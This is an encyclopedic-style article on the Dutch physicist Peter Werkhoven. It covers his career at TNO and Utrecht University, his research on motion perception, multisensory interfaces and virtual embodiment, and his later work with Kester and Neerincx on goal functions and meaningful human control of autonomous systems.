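# Peter Werkhoven, TNO chief scientist and Utrecht University professor: career and research

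## Education and career at TNO and Utrecht University

Peter Werkhoven (born 1959) is a Dutch physicist who worked for about three decades at TNO, the Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research, and became its chief scientist. While there, he was also a professor of computer science at Utrecht University, where he studied how people perceive and act in virtual worlds. From 2018 he co-wrote papers on how people should set the goals of autonomous systems (machines that choose their own actions to reach a goal) and on who is responsible for those goals. He retired from TNO in October 2025.

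### From physics to defence research

The best source for Werkhoven's early career is his entry in Utrecht University's catalogue of professors, *Prof.dr. P.J. Werkhoven*. He studied physics at Utrecht and received his doctorate there on 17 May 1990 with a thesis on human vision, *Visual perceptions of successive order*. His supervisor, J.J. Koenderink, was also a physicist who worked on vision.

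According to Utrecht's catalogue, Werkhoven held a special chair in multimedia interaction at the University of Amsterdam and was research director at TNO Defence and Security before becoming a professor at Utrecht in 2006. The catalogue gives no dates for either earlier post. The Org's *Peter Werkhoven*, an unofficial profile on a website that collects company organisation charts, dates his start at TNO to March 1994. This date may be unreliable, because the same profile lists him as a full professor at Amsterdam, which is a higher post than the special chair in Utrecht's catalogue. Neither source covers the years between 1990 and 1994, right after his doctorate.

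### What TNO does

TNO is an intermediary between universities and the companies and ministries that use research. The physicist and Nobel laureate Hendrik Lorentz advised the Dutch government to set up an institute for applied science, and a 1932 law created TNO. According to its 2022 annual report, TNO is an independent organisation that does research for public and private clients and has a statutory task of maintaining the government's knowledge in certain fields, including defence and the geological survey. It had 3,897 employees at the end of that year.

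A yearly government contribution pays for TNO's early-stage research, which develops knowledge that no single client has a claim on yet. Once a client wants a specific application, perhaps to gain an edge over competitors, the work becomes contract research and the client pays the full cost. TNO also licenses its patents and founds companies to bring its findings to market.

TNO received €298.7 million from the government in 2022 and another €291.9 million from contracts, according to its 2023 financial statements. More than a third of the contract money also came from government bodies, so although TNO works with industry, most of its funding is public.

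Werkhoven directed defence research at TNO, which has worked in this field since 1947 and describes itself as the "house laboratory" of the Dutch defence ministry. A separate Council for Defence Research, with powers fixed by law, sets policy for the defence unit. Research on perception, Werkhoven's subject, is relevant to defence because soldiers train in simulators and operate machines from a distance, and both depend on what people can see, hear and feel through an interface.

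### The chairs in Amsterdam and Utrecht

A special chair is a professorship that an outside body, typically a foundation, establishes at a university. That body proposes a field and usually pays for the post, and the university agrees to host it. The professor (in Dutch, a *bijzonder hoogleraar*) normally works there part-time while keeping a main job elsewhere, but can teach and supervise doctoral students like other professors.

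Werkhoven took up his first chair at Utrecht on 1 July 2006, in the computer science department's Centre for Advanced Gaming and Simulation. The Lorentz-van Iterson fund, a TNO foundation, established the chair. Its subject was multimodal interaction in virtual environments, or how people use several senses together to find their way and get things done in a computer-simulated world.

The catalogue does not give the fund's reasons for founding the professorship, but the way TNO works suggests some. Contract research draws on existing knowledge, often produced at universities. A TNO director who is also a professor can supervise doctoral work on questions that no client would pay for yet, and meets graduates whom TNO may want to hire. The university gets a teacher who knows what the users of research need. TNO clearly sees such people as an asset, since it lists 42 professors in its key figures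 for 2022, alongside 1,013 publications and 876 patents.

Werkhoven's two jobs overlapped substantially. His TNO staff profile, *Peter Werkhoven*, connects the research of his Utrecht chair to specific TNO programmes, including those on human factors, remotely controlled robots and artificial intelligence. The same research could therefore serve both a doctoral thesis and a TNO programme.

On 1 June 2016, Utrecht University replaced Werkhoven's special chair with a regular one in the same subject. The formal appointment was made on 9 January 2017, with effect from the earlier date. The catalogue gives the reason only as "change of appointment". The university had now taken over a subject that TNO's fund had introduced ten years before, so the field no longer depended on a sponsor's continued interest. Werkhoven still worked for TNO.

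### Chief scientific officer, then chief scientist

Later in his career, Werkhoven sat on TNO's executive board as chief scientific officer and shared responsibility for running the organisation. He then became chief scientist and advised the board from outside.

TNO's board members are appointed by royal decree, one on the recommendation of the defence minister and the others on that of the minister of economic affairs, according to TNO's *Executive Board* page. The date of Werkhoven's appointment has to be inferred. Savastano (2014) reported that J.T.F. Keurentjes would become chief scientific officer on 1 February 2014. The Staatscourant's *Besluit van 29 maart 2019, nr. 2019000592, houdende eervol ontslag van leden* (2019), a royal decree in the government gazette, discharged Keurentjes from the board with effect from 1 January 2019. TNO's accounts for 2021 show Werkhoven as a board member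 for the whole of 2020. If he took over Keurentjes's seat, as the shared title suggests, he joined the board between the start of 2019 and the start of 2020. His first paper on the goals of autonomous systems, from 2018, would then predate his time on the board.

TNO's *Jaarverslag 2020*, its *2021 Annual Report* and its annual report for 2022 all list Werkhoven as chief scientific officer. He served under Paul de Krom, who stepped down as chief executive on 1 February 2022, and then under Tjark Tjin-A-Tsoi, whose nomination TNO (2022) announced later that month and who started on 1 June. In 2022 he also sat on the nine-member board of Stichting TKI HTSM, a foundation that supports joint research by companies and public institutes in high-tech systems and materials.

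At the end of 2022 Werkhoven decided, in consultation with TNO's supervisory board, to leave the executive board for personal reasons. He stepped down on 1 January 2023 and stayed on as chief scientist, working three-quarters of full time. TNO did not appoint another chief scientific officer to the board. Its 2023 accounts list three serving members, down from four, and the board still has three.

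From then on, TNO's chief scientist could influence the executive board's decisions but was not a member of the board. TNO (2025) gave the fullest description of the job when it named Werkhoven's successor. The chief scientist safeguards the integrity and quality of TNO's research and chairs its Science Board, which consists of the science directors of all the units. The chief scientist also handles matters that involve several units, such as partnerships with universities and with NWO, the Dutch national research funder, and monitors important scientific and technological trends and advises the executive board on them. This describes the post in late 2025, and Werkhoven's duties in 2023 may have differed in detail.

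When a client pays the full cost of a study, it may well prefer a particular result. One of TNO's core values is that commercial or other interests should not improperly influence its findings. To safeguard quality, an outside committee audits each unit's technology portfolio every four years. It makes some sense for the person overseeing integrity and quality to also answer to a university, where colleagues judge research by standards other than a client's satisfaction.

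### Advice to the government on innovation

While he was chief scientist, Werkhoven also joined the Advisory Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, known by its Dutch initials as the AWTI. Computable, a Dutch trade publication on information technology, gave the starting date as 1 February. The year was 2024, since the University of Groningen's *Media coverage* page dates the article to 31 January 2024. (Groningen kept track of it because the council's other new member, the geneticist Cisca Wijmenga, works there.)

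The council originates in a 1990 law. It first advised on science and technology policy, and a later reform of the Dutch advisory bodies added innovation, according to the evaluation report *Evaluatie AWTI 2019-2022*. It produces three to five reports a year for the government or parliament. These address long-term questions and consider developments in other countries, according to AWTI's *Werkprogramma 2025*. That programme lists Werkhoven as a member, so he was still on the council a year after his appointment.

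The council's remit covers all of science and innovation policy, so Computable's headline, which had Werkhoven advising the government on AI, was too narrow. The remarks the article quotes from him do not mention AI. He considered the speed, focus and quality of innovation crucial to meeting the country's social and economic challenges. He wanted a "systems approach", in which social, technological and institutional innovation advance together, and seamless cooperation between fundamental and applied research and with companies and governments. The reasoning behind a systems approach is that a new technology can work well and still fail to spread because the rules or habits around it have not changed, so it is a mistake to fund only the technology and expect those changes to follow.

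Much of this was already TNO's position. In 2022, Werkhoven's last year on the executive board, the supervisory board pressed for more focus in TNO's strategy, and TNO launched a programme called "Systems Innovation". Tjin-A-Tsoi wrote in that year's annual report that the question was less whether an innovation would come than who would achieve it first. Werkhoven's remarks are also brief, and general enough that few people in Dutch science policy would object to them. For instance, focus means that some fields get less, but he did not name any. His point about fundamental and applied research probably draws most on his own experience, since he had by then been doing both for at least eighteen years.

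### Retirement from TNO

Werkhoven retired in October 2025. On 16 December TNO announced that Christa Hooijer would succeed him as chief scientist on 1 January 2026. Hooijer studied applied physics and spent nearly twenty years at NWO and at a Dutch foundation for physics research before joining TNO in 2019. She remains director of science and technology for the Defence, Safety & Security unit, so TNO again has a chief scientist who has directed its defence research.

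He seems to have continued teaching at Utrecht after his TNO job ended. The web page for *INFOMMMI (Multimodal Interaction)*, a Utrecht University course on perception and interface design, lists him as the teacher of the first four of seven lectures in the third quarter of the 2025/26 academic year, after his retirement. The listing is probably up to date, because it names a new teacher for the remaining lectures, Abdallah El Ali, in place of W. Hürst, who gave them in earlier years.

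It is harder to establish whether Werkhoven still holds the chair itself. Utrecht University's catalogue lists no end date for the regular professorship, which is some evidence that he does. But retired professors often continue lecturing for a while, and a catalogue entry can be out of date.

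## Research on perception and on interfaces for virtual worlds

Werkhoven's early research was about how people see motion. By the 2010s he was studying how people navigate virtual worlds, give commands in them and come to feel a virtual body as their own. Most of this work was psychophysics, which measures how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. An experimenter shows someone a tightly controlled display, asks for a simple judgement, and infers from many such judgements how the senses work.

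TNO names training simulators, the remote operation of robots and the responsible development of AI as practical uses of his research. The last of these relates to his later interest in controlling autonomous systems. Utrecht University gives serious gaming (games with a purpose beyond entertainment) as the application of his chair.

### Motion defined by texture

After his doctorate and before joining TNO, Werkhoven worked at New York University with George Sperling and Charles Chubb, who had shown that people can see motion that the standard theories of the time could not explain. They submitted their main joint paper, *The Dimensionality of Texture-Defined Motion* (Werkhoven, Sperling and Chubb, 1993), in August 1991. Werkhoven was back in Utrecht by the time it appeared.

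A simple detector can register a bright object moving across a dark background by multiplying the light at one point by the light at a neighbouring point a moment later. The product is large if the object has moved from the first point to the second.

When a patch of fine stripes jumps sideways across a grey screen, with its stripes shifted at random on every jump, people clearly see the patch move, but the detector registers nothing. The patch is on average exactly as bright as the background, and a light stripe is as likely to land where a dark one was as where a light one was, so the products cancel out. Vision scientists have several names for this, and the preferred term in *Motion Perception Human Psychophysics* (2013), a review chapter, is "second-order motion".

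Chubb and Sperling had already proposed a two-step explanation. First, a "texture grabber" filters the image so that light stripes give a positive signal and dark stripes a negative one, then makes both signals positive. The result depends on how much texture is at a place, not on where the stripes fall. Second, the ordinary motion computation runs on this result instead of on the light itself.

It remained unclear how many texture grabbers the visual system uses for this. There could be several, each for a different stripe width. Many psychologists also thought that the visual system tracks motion by matching similar features from one moment to the next. Both ideas suggest that similarity between patches should matter.

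Werkhoven and colleagues tested this with a ring divided into eight sectors. In odd frames, the sectors alternated between a standard striped texture and a variable one. Even frames showed only standard patches, separated by plain grey, and the ring was turned by half a sector so that each patch lay midway between the previous positions of a standard patch and a variable one. The ring appeared to turn one way if observers linked standard patches to each other, and the other way if they linked standard patches to variable ones. Each trial lasted about a second, and observers pressed a button to report the direction.

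The two main observers were Werkhoven and a colleague. Each made several thousand judgements, seeing every combination of stripe width and contrast 36 times. Several people who did not know the hypothesis confirmed the main findings.

When the variable patches had stripes about four times as wide as the standard ones, observers at high contrast always saw motion in the direction that linked unlike patches. The two directions were already in balance at a contrast of 0.22 for Werkhoven and 0.36 for his colleague, on a scale from 0 to 1, below the standard texture's contrast of 0.5. If likeness determined the direction, observers would always have seen motion in the standard-to-standard direction.

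The single-channel theory explains this by assigning each patch just one number, its "activity":

activity = contrast × F(stripe frequency)

The function F decreases as the stripes get finer. The strength of motion between two patches is the product of their activities. Suppose the standard patch has an activity of 2 and the variable patch 3. The standard-to-standard path has a strength of 2 × 2 = 4 and the mixed path 2 × 3 = 6, so the mixed path dominates even though its patches look different.

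This result alone does not rule out several channels, so the experimenters swapped the two textures. The mixed path now competed with a path made only of variable patches. If there were only one channel, the balance point should stay the same, because the paths in both displays are equal exactly when the two textures produce equal activity in that channel. If several channels added their contributions, the balance point would stay the same only if the textures matched in every channel, which is unlikely for wide and narrow stripes. The balance points agreed in 14 of 16 cases. Both exceptions involved the finest stripes, where similarity between the textures may have had a small effect.

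Activity also differs from the contrast people consciously see. In a separate test, the two observers judged wide stripes to look as strong as the standard at contrasts of 0.47 and 0.44, well above the levels that balanced the motion. Two textures can therefore look different but have the same effect on the part of the visual system that computes motion.

The theory covers only textures made of parallel stripes that differ in width and contrast. Chubb and Sperling had found that differences in orientation can also carry motion, and these may need another channel. When Werkhoven viewed the display with its parts split between his two eyes, the balance points moved apart, to about 0.2 and 0.1, which also suggested a second mechanism. In *Perception of Apparent Motion Between Dissimilar Gratings* (1994), Werkhoven, Sperling and Chubb then studied how the effect depends on space and time.

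The 1993 paper also suggested, more tentatively, that motion of light and motion of texture share a final processing stage. Clifford (1998) modelled them with two distinct channels, one of which starts with a texture grabber. This model is compatible with the single-channel theory, which is only about texture, but counts against a shared final stage.

### Combining sight and touch

Werkhoven had begun moving into research on virtual worlds by 1999, when he published the first of three papers with N.H. Bakker and P.O. Passenier on how people stay oriented in virtual environments. His most frequent co-author in the following years was Jan van Erp, of TNO's department of perceptual and cognitive systems in Soesterberg. Van Erp co-wrote 14 of the 18 papers by Werkhoven that the academic database Neurotree lists from 2008 to 2014.

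Much of this work concerned multisensory integration, the way the brain combines signals from several senses into a single perception. For example, someone who sees one flash while feeling two taps will sometimes report two flashes. In earlier experiments on such effects, participants knew beforehand which sense they had to report, so they could concentrate on it. The results therefore reflected both how strongly one sense influences another and how well participants could ignore the sense they did not need.

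In *Counting visual and tactile events* (2009), Werkhoven, van Erp and Philippi gave participants one, two or three flashes together with one, two or three taps, and asked how many they had perceived in one of the senses. In one condition, participants learned which sense to report before the stimuli came, while in the other they learned it only afterwards and so had to attend to both.

When participants did not know in advance whether to report flashes or taps, flashes affected the reported number of taps more than taps affected the reported number of flashes. Knowing in advance reduced both effects, but it reduced the effect of flashes more, and irrelevant taps were harder to ignore than irrelevant flashes. So vision has the stronger automatic influence, but people are also better at suppressing it.

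This helps explain an earlier, apparently opposite result. In *Vision and touch are automatically integrated for the perception of sequences*, Bresciani, Dammeier and Ernst had people count flashes in one session and taps in another, and found that touch influenced vision more than vision influenced touch. Their participants always knew which sense to count, and in that situation flashes are easier to ignore than taps.

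Chen, Maurer and colleagues (2017) later found, in *Central–peripheral differences in audiovisual and visuotactile event perception*, that taps affected reports of flashes more at the edge of vision than at its centre. They attributed this difference to a shift in how readily people reported an extra flash (their criterion), not to a change in how well they could tell one flash from two. The number of flashes people report can therefore change without the same change in what they perceive. Macaluso (2016) describes the broader question of how attention and multisensory integration interact as complex and controversial.

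Tom Philippi, the third author of the counting study, completed his doctoral thesis, *Benefits of multisensory presentation on perception, memory and navigation*, under Werkhoven and van Erp in 2012. He found that people estimate the number of events better when their senses receive matching information. This case is more useful to a designer, who can choose to send the same message through two senses.

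Werkhoven and van Erp applied this idea to brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn measured brain activity into commands for a computer. The type they studied presents a series of stimuli, each standing for an option such as "left" or "right". The user silently counts the stimuli for the option they want and ignores the rest. About 300 milliseconds after a stimulus the user is attending to, the voltage at the scalp rises, mostly over the top and back of the head. This response is called the P300. Software compares the responses to the stimuli and selects the option the user seemed to be attending to.

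Most such interfaces use flashing lights and work best when the user looks straight at the right one. This does not suit people who cannot direct their gaze, or drivers and gamers who need their eyes for something else. Interfaces that do not rely on eye movements are less accurate. In *Gaze-independent ERP-BCIs*, Marieke Thurlings, Anne-Marie Brouwer and colleagues (2014) tried to improve one by adding touch to vision. Thurlings and Brouwer had already worked with van Erp and Werkhoven on a version with lights on a display and vibrations around the waist. Adding touch had not strengthened the P300 in that version, and they suspected that the lights and vibrations were too far apart.

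For the new study, ten male students looked at a fixed cross while wearing a small light and a vibrating element on each index finger. They had to select the left or the right finger by counting its signals, while eight electrodes recorded their brain activity. The signals were lights, vibrations, or both together. In one condition with both, the light and the vibration came from the same finger, and in another, from opposite fingers.

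Light and vibration on the same finger produced a much larger P300 than either did alone. On a measure that combines the height, duration and spread of the response, the average was 527, against 169 for light and 237 for vibration. Accuracy was also higher, at 83%. With light and vibration on opposite fingers, average accuracy stayed below 70%, the usual threshold for effective control, even after ten repetitions. The P300 was also weaker in that condition, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

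The participants could also attend to only the light or only the vibration of a combined signal without losing accuracy, as long as the software had been trained on data from the same kind of attention. If it had been trained on data from attention to the other sense, accuracy fell to 72–73%. A user who wants to switch freely between the senses would do better with software trained on attention to both.

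The comparison shows convincingly that adding touch helped, but the interface was still far from practical. It offered only two options, left and right, so guessing would be right half the time. A single choice took about seven and a half seconds at the six repetitions that the researchers considered most suitable. The accuracy figures rest on six test selections per person in each condition, or sixty in all. Zhang, Zhou and Jiang (2020) later used the same principle of matching locations in *A 36-Class Bimodal ERP Brain-Computer Interface Using Location-Congruent Auditory-Tactile Stimuli*, with 36 options and with sounds instead of lights, for people who have lost their sight.

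### Landmarks in virtual mazes

People get lost more easily in virtual environments than in real ones, and according to Philippi's thesis, the lack of sensory information is an important cause. Many virtual worlds are purely visual. In *Navigating virtual mazes*, Werkhoven, van Erp and Philippi (2014) asked whether landmarks that people both see and hear would help them remember a place and move around in it.

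They built mazes in the video game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, each with ten open spaces and thirteen corridors. A white cube in each space served as a landmark. Depending on the condition, it showed a line drawing (a donkey, for instance), played the matching sound, or did both. The sound started only when the cube was in view, which prevented people from simply walking towards the noise. They may have done so in an earlier experiment by other researchers, where landmarks could be heard through the walls.

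Nineteen students explored one maze in each condition for 90 seconds while repeating "a-b-c" aloud to stop them memorising the route in words. They then drew a map of the maze, listed the neighbours of three landmarks, placed all the landmarks on a correct map, and finally walked to five landmarks in a set order.

| Task | Result with sound and picture together |
|---|---|
| Drawing a map | About eight landmarks recalled, against six with either sense alone; about 70% more corridors |
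| Listing neighbouring landmarks | Better than sound alone; no significant difference from pictures alone |
| Placing landmarks on a map | No gain: 5.1 correct, against 4.8 for sound and 5.4 for pictures |
| Walking to five landmarks | Shorter routes and less time than with either sense alone |

The walking task is the strongest evidence because it measures what a designer of virtual worlds cares about. Its results come from sixteen people, after Werkhoven and colleagues excluded three who took exceptionally long. Results for sound alone and pictures alone did not differ significantly, so a landmark that people can only hear may be about as useful as one they can only see.

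The evidence on spatial memory is weaker than it looks. A corridor in the drawing counted only if the participant had recalled the landmarks at both ends, so people who remembered more landmarks had more corridors that could count. If people recalled landmarks at random, going from six to eight out of ten would raise the number of corridors that could count from about four to about eight. That could produce the 70% gain without any better memory of the layout. The task that most directly tested memory for location, placing landmarks on a correct map, showed no benefit. The paper suggests that memories may have faded by then, or that people's mental maps did not line up with the printed one. It is also possible that using two senses mainly helps people remember what they came across, and that this is enough to help them find their way.

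Philippi's thesis reports a separate memory experiment, in which presenting items to two senses helped only when the items were meaningful. A braying donkey should therefore be a better landmark than a coloured shape with an arbitrary tone.

The participants also sat at a keyboard, so they had none of the bodily sensations of walking and turning. Iggena, Jeung and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multisensory input modulates memory-guided spatial navigation in humans* that navigation studies often lack the full range of sensory information because participants stay in one place.

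### Feeling ownership of an extra body

Operating a robot from a distance might be easier if the robot's arm felt like the operator's own. Werkhoven and Nina Rosa studied how such a feeling arises, and he was one of three advisers on her doctoral thesis, *Supernumerary Embodiment in Multimodal Augmented Reality Games* (2021). The thesis concerns augmented reality, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real surroundings, whereas virtual reality replaces those surroundings.

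Under the right conditions, people can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own. In *Embodying an Extra Virtual Body in Augmented Reality*, a short paper from 2019, Rosa, van Bommel and colleagues tested whether this also works for a whole extra body while people can still see their real one. The 34 participants each wore a headset with cameras that showed the real room, and saw a life-sized virtual body from behind, two metres in front of them. They moved their outstretched arms for three minutes while the virtual arms either copied these movements or played back recorded ones. The virtual body was either human-like or not. A virtual knife then appeared and made stabbing motions, while electrodes measured the rise in participants' skin conductance, a sign of alarm. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire.

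Participants felt that they controlled the virtual body when its arms copied their own movements. They also gave higher ratings for ownership, the feeling that the body was theirs, but these ratings remained low overall. Making the body look more human had no clear effect. Only a few participants felt that they were in two places at once. A cautious interpretation is that people readily feel in control of an extra body but rarely feel that they own it.

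The knife test seems to support the effect of movement, but its printed statistics are inconsistent. The paper reports p < 0.0034, but an F value of 1.294 with 1 and 31 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.26, which is not significant. At least one of these numbers must be a misprint, so the questionnaire is the better evidence.

Other researchers have reported a stronger effect in full virtual reality. *New VR experiments show how people can acquire, perceive and control* (2022), a post by the International Society for Presence Research, describes a study in which participants controlled simulated robotic limbs and seemed to feel that they had gained new body parts. They also felt a vibration when the extra limb touched a ball. Rosa's participants had no such feedback and no task to perform, and they could see their real bodies. Any of these differences could explain why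 they felt less ownership.

Rosa and Werkhoven also studied a single extra hand, first in *The Supernumerary Hand Illusion in Augmented Reality* (Rosa, Veltkamp and colleagues, 2019) and then in *Embodiment and Performance in the Supernumerary Hand Illusion in Augmented Reality* (Rosa, Veltkamp and colleagues, 2021), which measured how well people performed with it. In the second study, which is more useful for remote operation, they concluded that ownership can improve performance, though not necessarily directly. It helps through agency, the feeling of being in control. Designers of remote-controlled robots should therefore probably focus more on making the robot's arm follow the operator's movements closely than on making it look human.

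## How he came to work on ethical AI with Leon Kester and Mark Neerincx

From 2018, Werkhoven also wrote about machines that have to act without a remote operator because events move too fast or the connection is too poor. People control such machines mainly by setting their goals in advance. He wrote his first paper on this with Leon Kester of TNO and Mark Neerincx, who worked at both TNO and Delft University of Technology.

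### From remote control to goals

There is no known interview, inaugural lecture or farewell lecture in which Werkhoven explains why he took up this subject. The order of his work is documented, but his motive has to be inferred.

The slides of Werkhoven's December 2016 lecture, *We go virtual for real*, range from the psychophysics of motion to virtual reality, remotely operated robots and brain implants, but do not mention ethics or the goals of machines. One slide describes a workstation that TNO built for the European Space Agency in 1999 to drive a rover on another planet. Ordinary remote control fails with the signal delay of 4.3 minutes, so the operator drove through a virtual copy of the terrain, which the system updated.

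The same slides show a TNO robot for clearing explosives. *Towards Digital Life* (Werkhoven, 2022), a paper on the future of AI, describes how control of such robots might change. At the time, an operator controlled the robot completely, which took a lot of labour. The next step was to tell it where to go and which procedure to use. Within a decade, Werkhoven expected, people would send it to clear the explosives and it would choose its own method and weigh the safety risks itself. As operators specify less of what the robot does, more depends on how well someone has specified its goal. This is probably the clearest link between his old subject and his new one, although he described it four years after the first paper.

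He also based his argument on the limits of the human mind. In his view, evolution has made people very good at perceiving and moving, but their thinking is still "embryonic". Werkhoven cited research estimating that people consciously process no more than 60 bits of information per second, and he pointed to more than 200 biases demonstrated in experiments. People may therefore be too slow to step in during a traffic emergency or a fast cyberattack. For such cases he proposed "human before the loop" control, in which people give the machine a sufficient moral code beforehand.

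The bit rate is a weak part of this argument. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), Werkhoven mentioned a similar figure, 50 bits per second, to the physicist David Deutsch. Deutsch doubted that the brain is that slow, since some of its processes run in parallel. But the argument depends only on people being too slow in some emergencies, which is true whatever the exact rate.

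Werkhoven gave a more practical reason in Computer Weekly's *AI in the Netherlands*, an interview from his time as chief scientist. He said that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons would not reach their full potential until they took human values into account in their decisions and could explain what they were doing. That would be reason enough for someone whose job at TNO is to get research into use. Both explanations are plausible, but he gave them after he had begun the work, so neither shows why he started it.

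He continued his perception research. TNO lists his research topics as including control of autonomous systems, brain-computer interfaces and the feeling of owning a virtual body. Utrecht University lists control of autonomous systems, multisensory perception and brain-machine interfaces as subjects of doctoral research under his chair. His paper on embodying an extra virtual body came out in 2019, a year after the first paper on machine goals.

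### What Kester and Neerincx brought

Kester's earlier papers were on networks of mobile sensors and on automated driving. Both involve machines that must keep working when conditions change or a part fails. A network of mobile sensors, for example, must calculate where each sensor should go next, which requires some measure of how useful the result would be. *Moral programming*, by Aliman and Kester, gives Kester's address as TNO's department of Intelligent Autonomous Systems.

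Neerincx studied human-machine teamwork, or how people and machines can divide tasks and exchange information. Werkhoven knew how people perceive and control machines. Judging by their fields, Kester probably contributed most to the ideas about self-management and goals, and Neerincx to those about cooperation.

They presented the paper at the European Conference on Cognitive Ergonomics in September 2018. Cognitive ergonomics is the study of how to design systems that suit the way people perceive, think and decide. According to the European Association of Cognitive Ergonomics' *ECCE 2018* page, the conference took place at Utrecht University and its special theme was modelling, simulation and games. That theme was very close to the subject of Werkhoven's chair, so he introduced his new topic to researchers in his old field.

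### Why rules are not enough

*Telling autonomous systems what to do* (Werkhoven, Kester and Neerincx, 2018) sets out three challenges for keeping meaningful control of autonomous systems. The first is that machines at the time could not handle failures and unexpected situations. Engineers cannot solve this by writing a procedure for every case, because there are too many combinations of situations and actions.

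Suppose a situation is described by 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether a cyclist is near and whether the camera works. There are 2 to the power of 20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. An engineer who spent one minute on each would need about two years without a break. If the machine can choose among ten actions, there are more than ten million pairs of situation and action to consider. Each further condition doubles these numbers.

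This count overstates the problem somewhat, because one rule can cover many situations. "Stop at a red light" applies whether or not it is raining. But broad rules can conflict, for instance when a car waiting at a red light is blocking an ambulance. Kester and four TNO colleagues, including Elands and Huizing, made this point in an article for the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*. They argued that the only way to resolve such conflicts is to weigh the usefulness of the possible actions.

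Werkhoven and colleagues wanted machines to become "self-aware", meaning able to assess and manage themselves, and assigned this challenge to computer science. The term does not imply consciousness. A self-aware car might detect that its camera has become unreliable and slow down, even if nobody had written a rule for that fault.

### Goal functions

The second challenge is to tell the machine what to aim for. Werkhoven and colleagues gave people the new role of providing goal functions, which score every possible outcome of a machine's actions. The functions include rules, norms, constraints and moral values.

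A goal function is a formula, so it can score every possible outcome without anyone writing the scores down one by one. This makes it more manageable than writing a rule for every situation. Elands and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that has to balance travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. Each goal gets a weight, and four weights can be enough to score any number of journeys. But the formula also scores outcomes that nobody considered when choosing the weights, and it may score them wrongly.

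Actions often have uncertain effects, so the machine also needs a rule for choosing between them. The usual one is to choose the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *o* is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the machine takes action *a*, and U(o) is the score the goal function gives it. The machine multiplies each outcome's probability by its score, adds up the results for all outcomes (Σ), and chooses the action with the highest sum.

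Suppose a car approaches a stopped bus, and a pedestrian might step out from behind it. Arriving on time scores 10, arriving slightly late scores 6, and hitting someone scores −2,000.

| Action | No collision | Collision | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.99 × 10 | 0.01 × −2,000 | −10.1 |
| Slow down | 0.9999 × 6 | 0.0001 × −2,000 | 5.8 |

The car slows down. If a collision scored only −100, the sums would be 8.9 and 6.0, and the same software would keep the car at its current speed. The decision changes at a collision score of about −394, so whoever sets that score decides how the car drives past buses.

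Elands and colleagues mentioned that a machine could also deal with uncertainty by choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This would not help here, because a collision is the worst outcome of both actions. The choice of rule is therefore also a moral one, and someone has to make it. They also suggested that engineers could add fixed rules as a "red line". The machine might then miss the best-scoring action, but people would find its behaviour easier to understand and trust.

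Agreeing on the scores is much harder than calculating with them. In the interview with Computer Weekly, Werkhoven separated how to express values mathematically from what a society's values are, which people disagree about. He thought medicine was further along than other fields because it already has elaborate ethical frameworks.

In TNO's *Arnon Grunberg on AI, creativity and morality* (2022), the novelist Arnon Grunberg objected to such scores in principle. If a car must hit either an elderly man or a mother with her child, Grunberg would leave it to chance. He argued that a society that decides in advance whom the car should hit creates second-class citizens, who enter the street knowing that a car would hit them rather than someone else. Werkhoven asked whether it would be moral progress for society to think through all possible situations beforehand. This is an odd suggestion, because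 he had written that there are too many situations to write procedures for. He may have meant that society should settle its values in advance and leave the procedures to the machine.

A goal function could meet part of Grunberg's objection. If it gives every death the same score and the two actions are otherwise equal, their sums are equal and the car can pick at random. But the moral model Werkhoven outlined for a self-driving car also includes intention and vulnerability, so people would count differently depending on who they are or what they were doing, which is what Grunberg objected to.

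### Machines that cooperate with people

The third challenge is that machines must understand people's social, cognitive, emotional and physical behaviour well enough to work with them. Werkhoven and colleagues also wanted machines to explain how they perform their tasks, and to set joint goals and make work agreements with people. For example, a rescue robot and a firefighter might agree that the robot searches empty rooms alone but reports before it moves an injured person.

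This challenge draws most directly on the authors' earlier fields. Work agreements belong to Neerincx's research on teamwork. Werkhoven's contribution is clearest in the understanding of people. His 2016 slides describe measuring a player's stress from heart rate, blood pressure, skin conductivity and brain signals, and then adjusting the causes of stress in the game. A machine could use the same signals to detect when the person working with it is overloaded.

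Explanations also have to suit the person who receives them. Werkhoven gave the example of telling someone that they would not qualify for a benefit if they earned more than 3,000 euros. This tells the person what would change the decision, but not how the software works. He accepted that people may sometimes have to trust good results they cannot fully understand, as patients do with complex treatments.

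The paper assigns both the second and third challenges to cognitive ergonomics. This makes sense for the third but is more surprising for the second, because moral values are usually a matter for philosophers or legislators. Specialists in human-machine interaction can help people express their values in a form a machine can use, but their expertise does not entitle them to choose those values. Werkhoven's later papers address who should choose them.

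### A rival account of meaningful human control

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. The principle is that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use force and so be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave a philosophical account of this principle in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a few months before Werkhoven's paper. They built on theories of when people are responsible for their own actions, and set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

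The first condition, "tracking", requires the system to respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts, and to behave differently if these were different. They illustrated the factual side with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was checking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers on its test photographs but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

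The second condition, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody meets this condition if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

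A goal function does well on the moral side of tracking because it makes people's reasons explicit, and the machine's behaviour can change when people change the weights. Elands and colleagues pointed out that the goals of conventional systems are often buried in the code, where they are hard to update.

It does not help with the factual side. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mentioned a driver who died in 2016 because a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for the sky. Even a very large penalty for hitting trucks would not have helped, because the car did not recognise the truck. The self-assessment in Werkhoven's first challenge might help, but only if the car can detect its own uncertainty. The wolf software shows that a system can be wrong without giving any sign of it.

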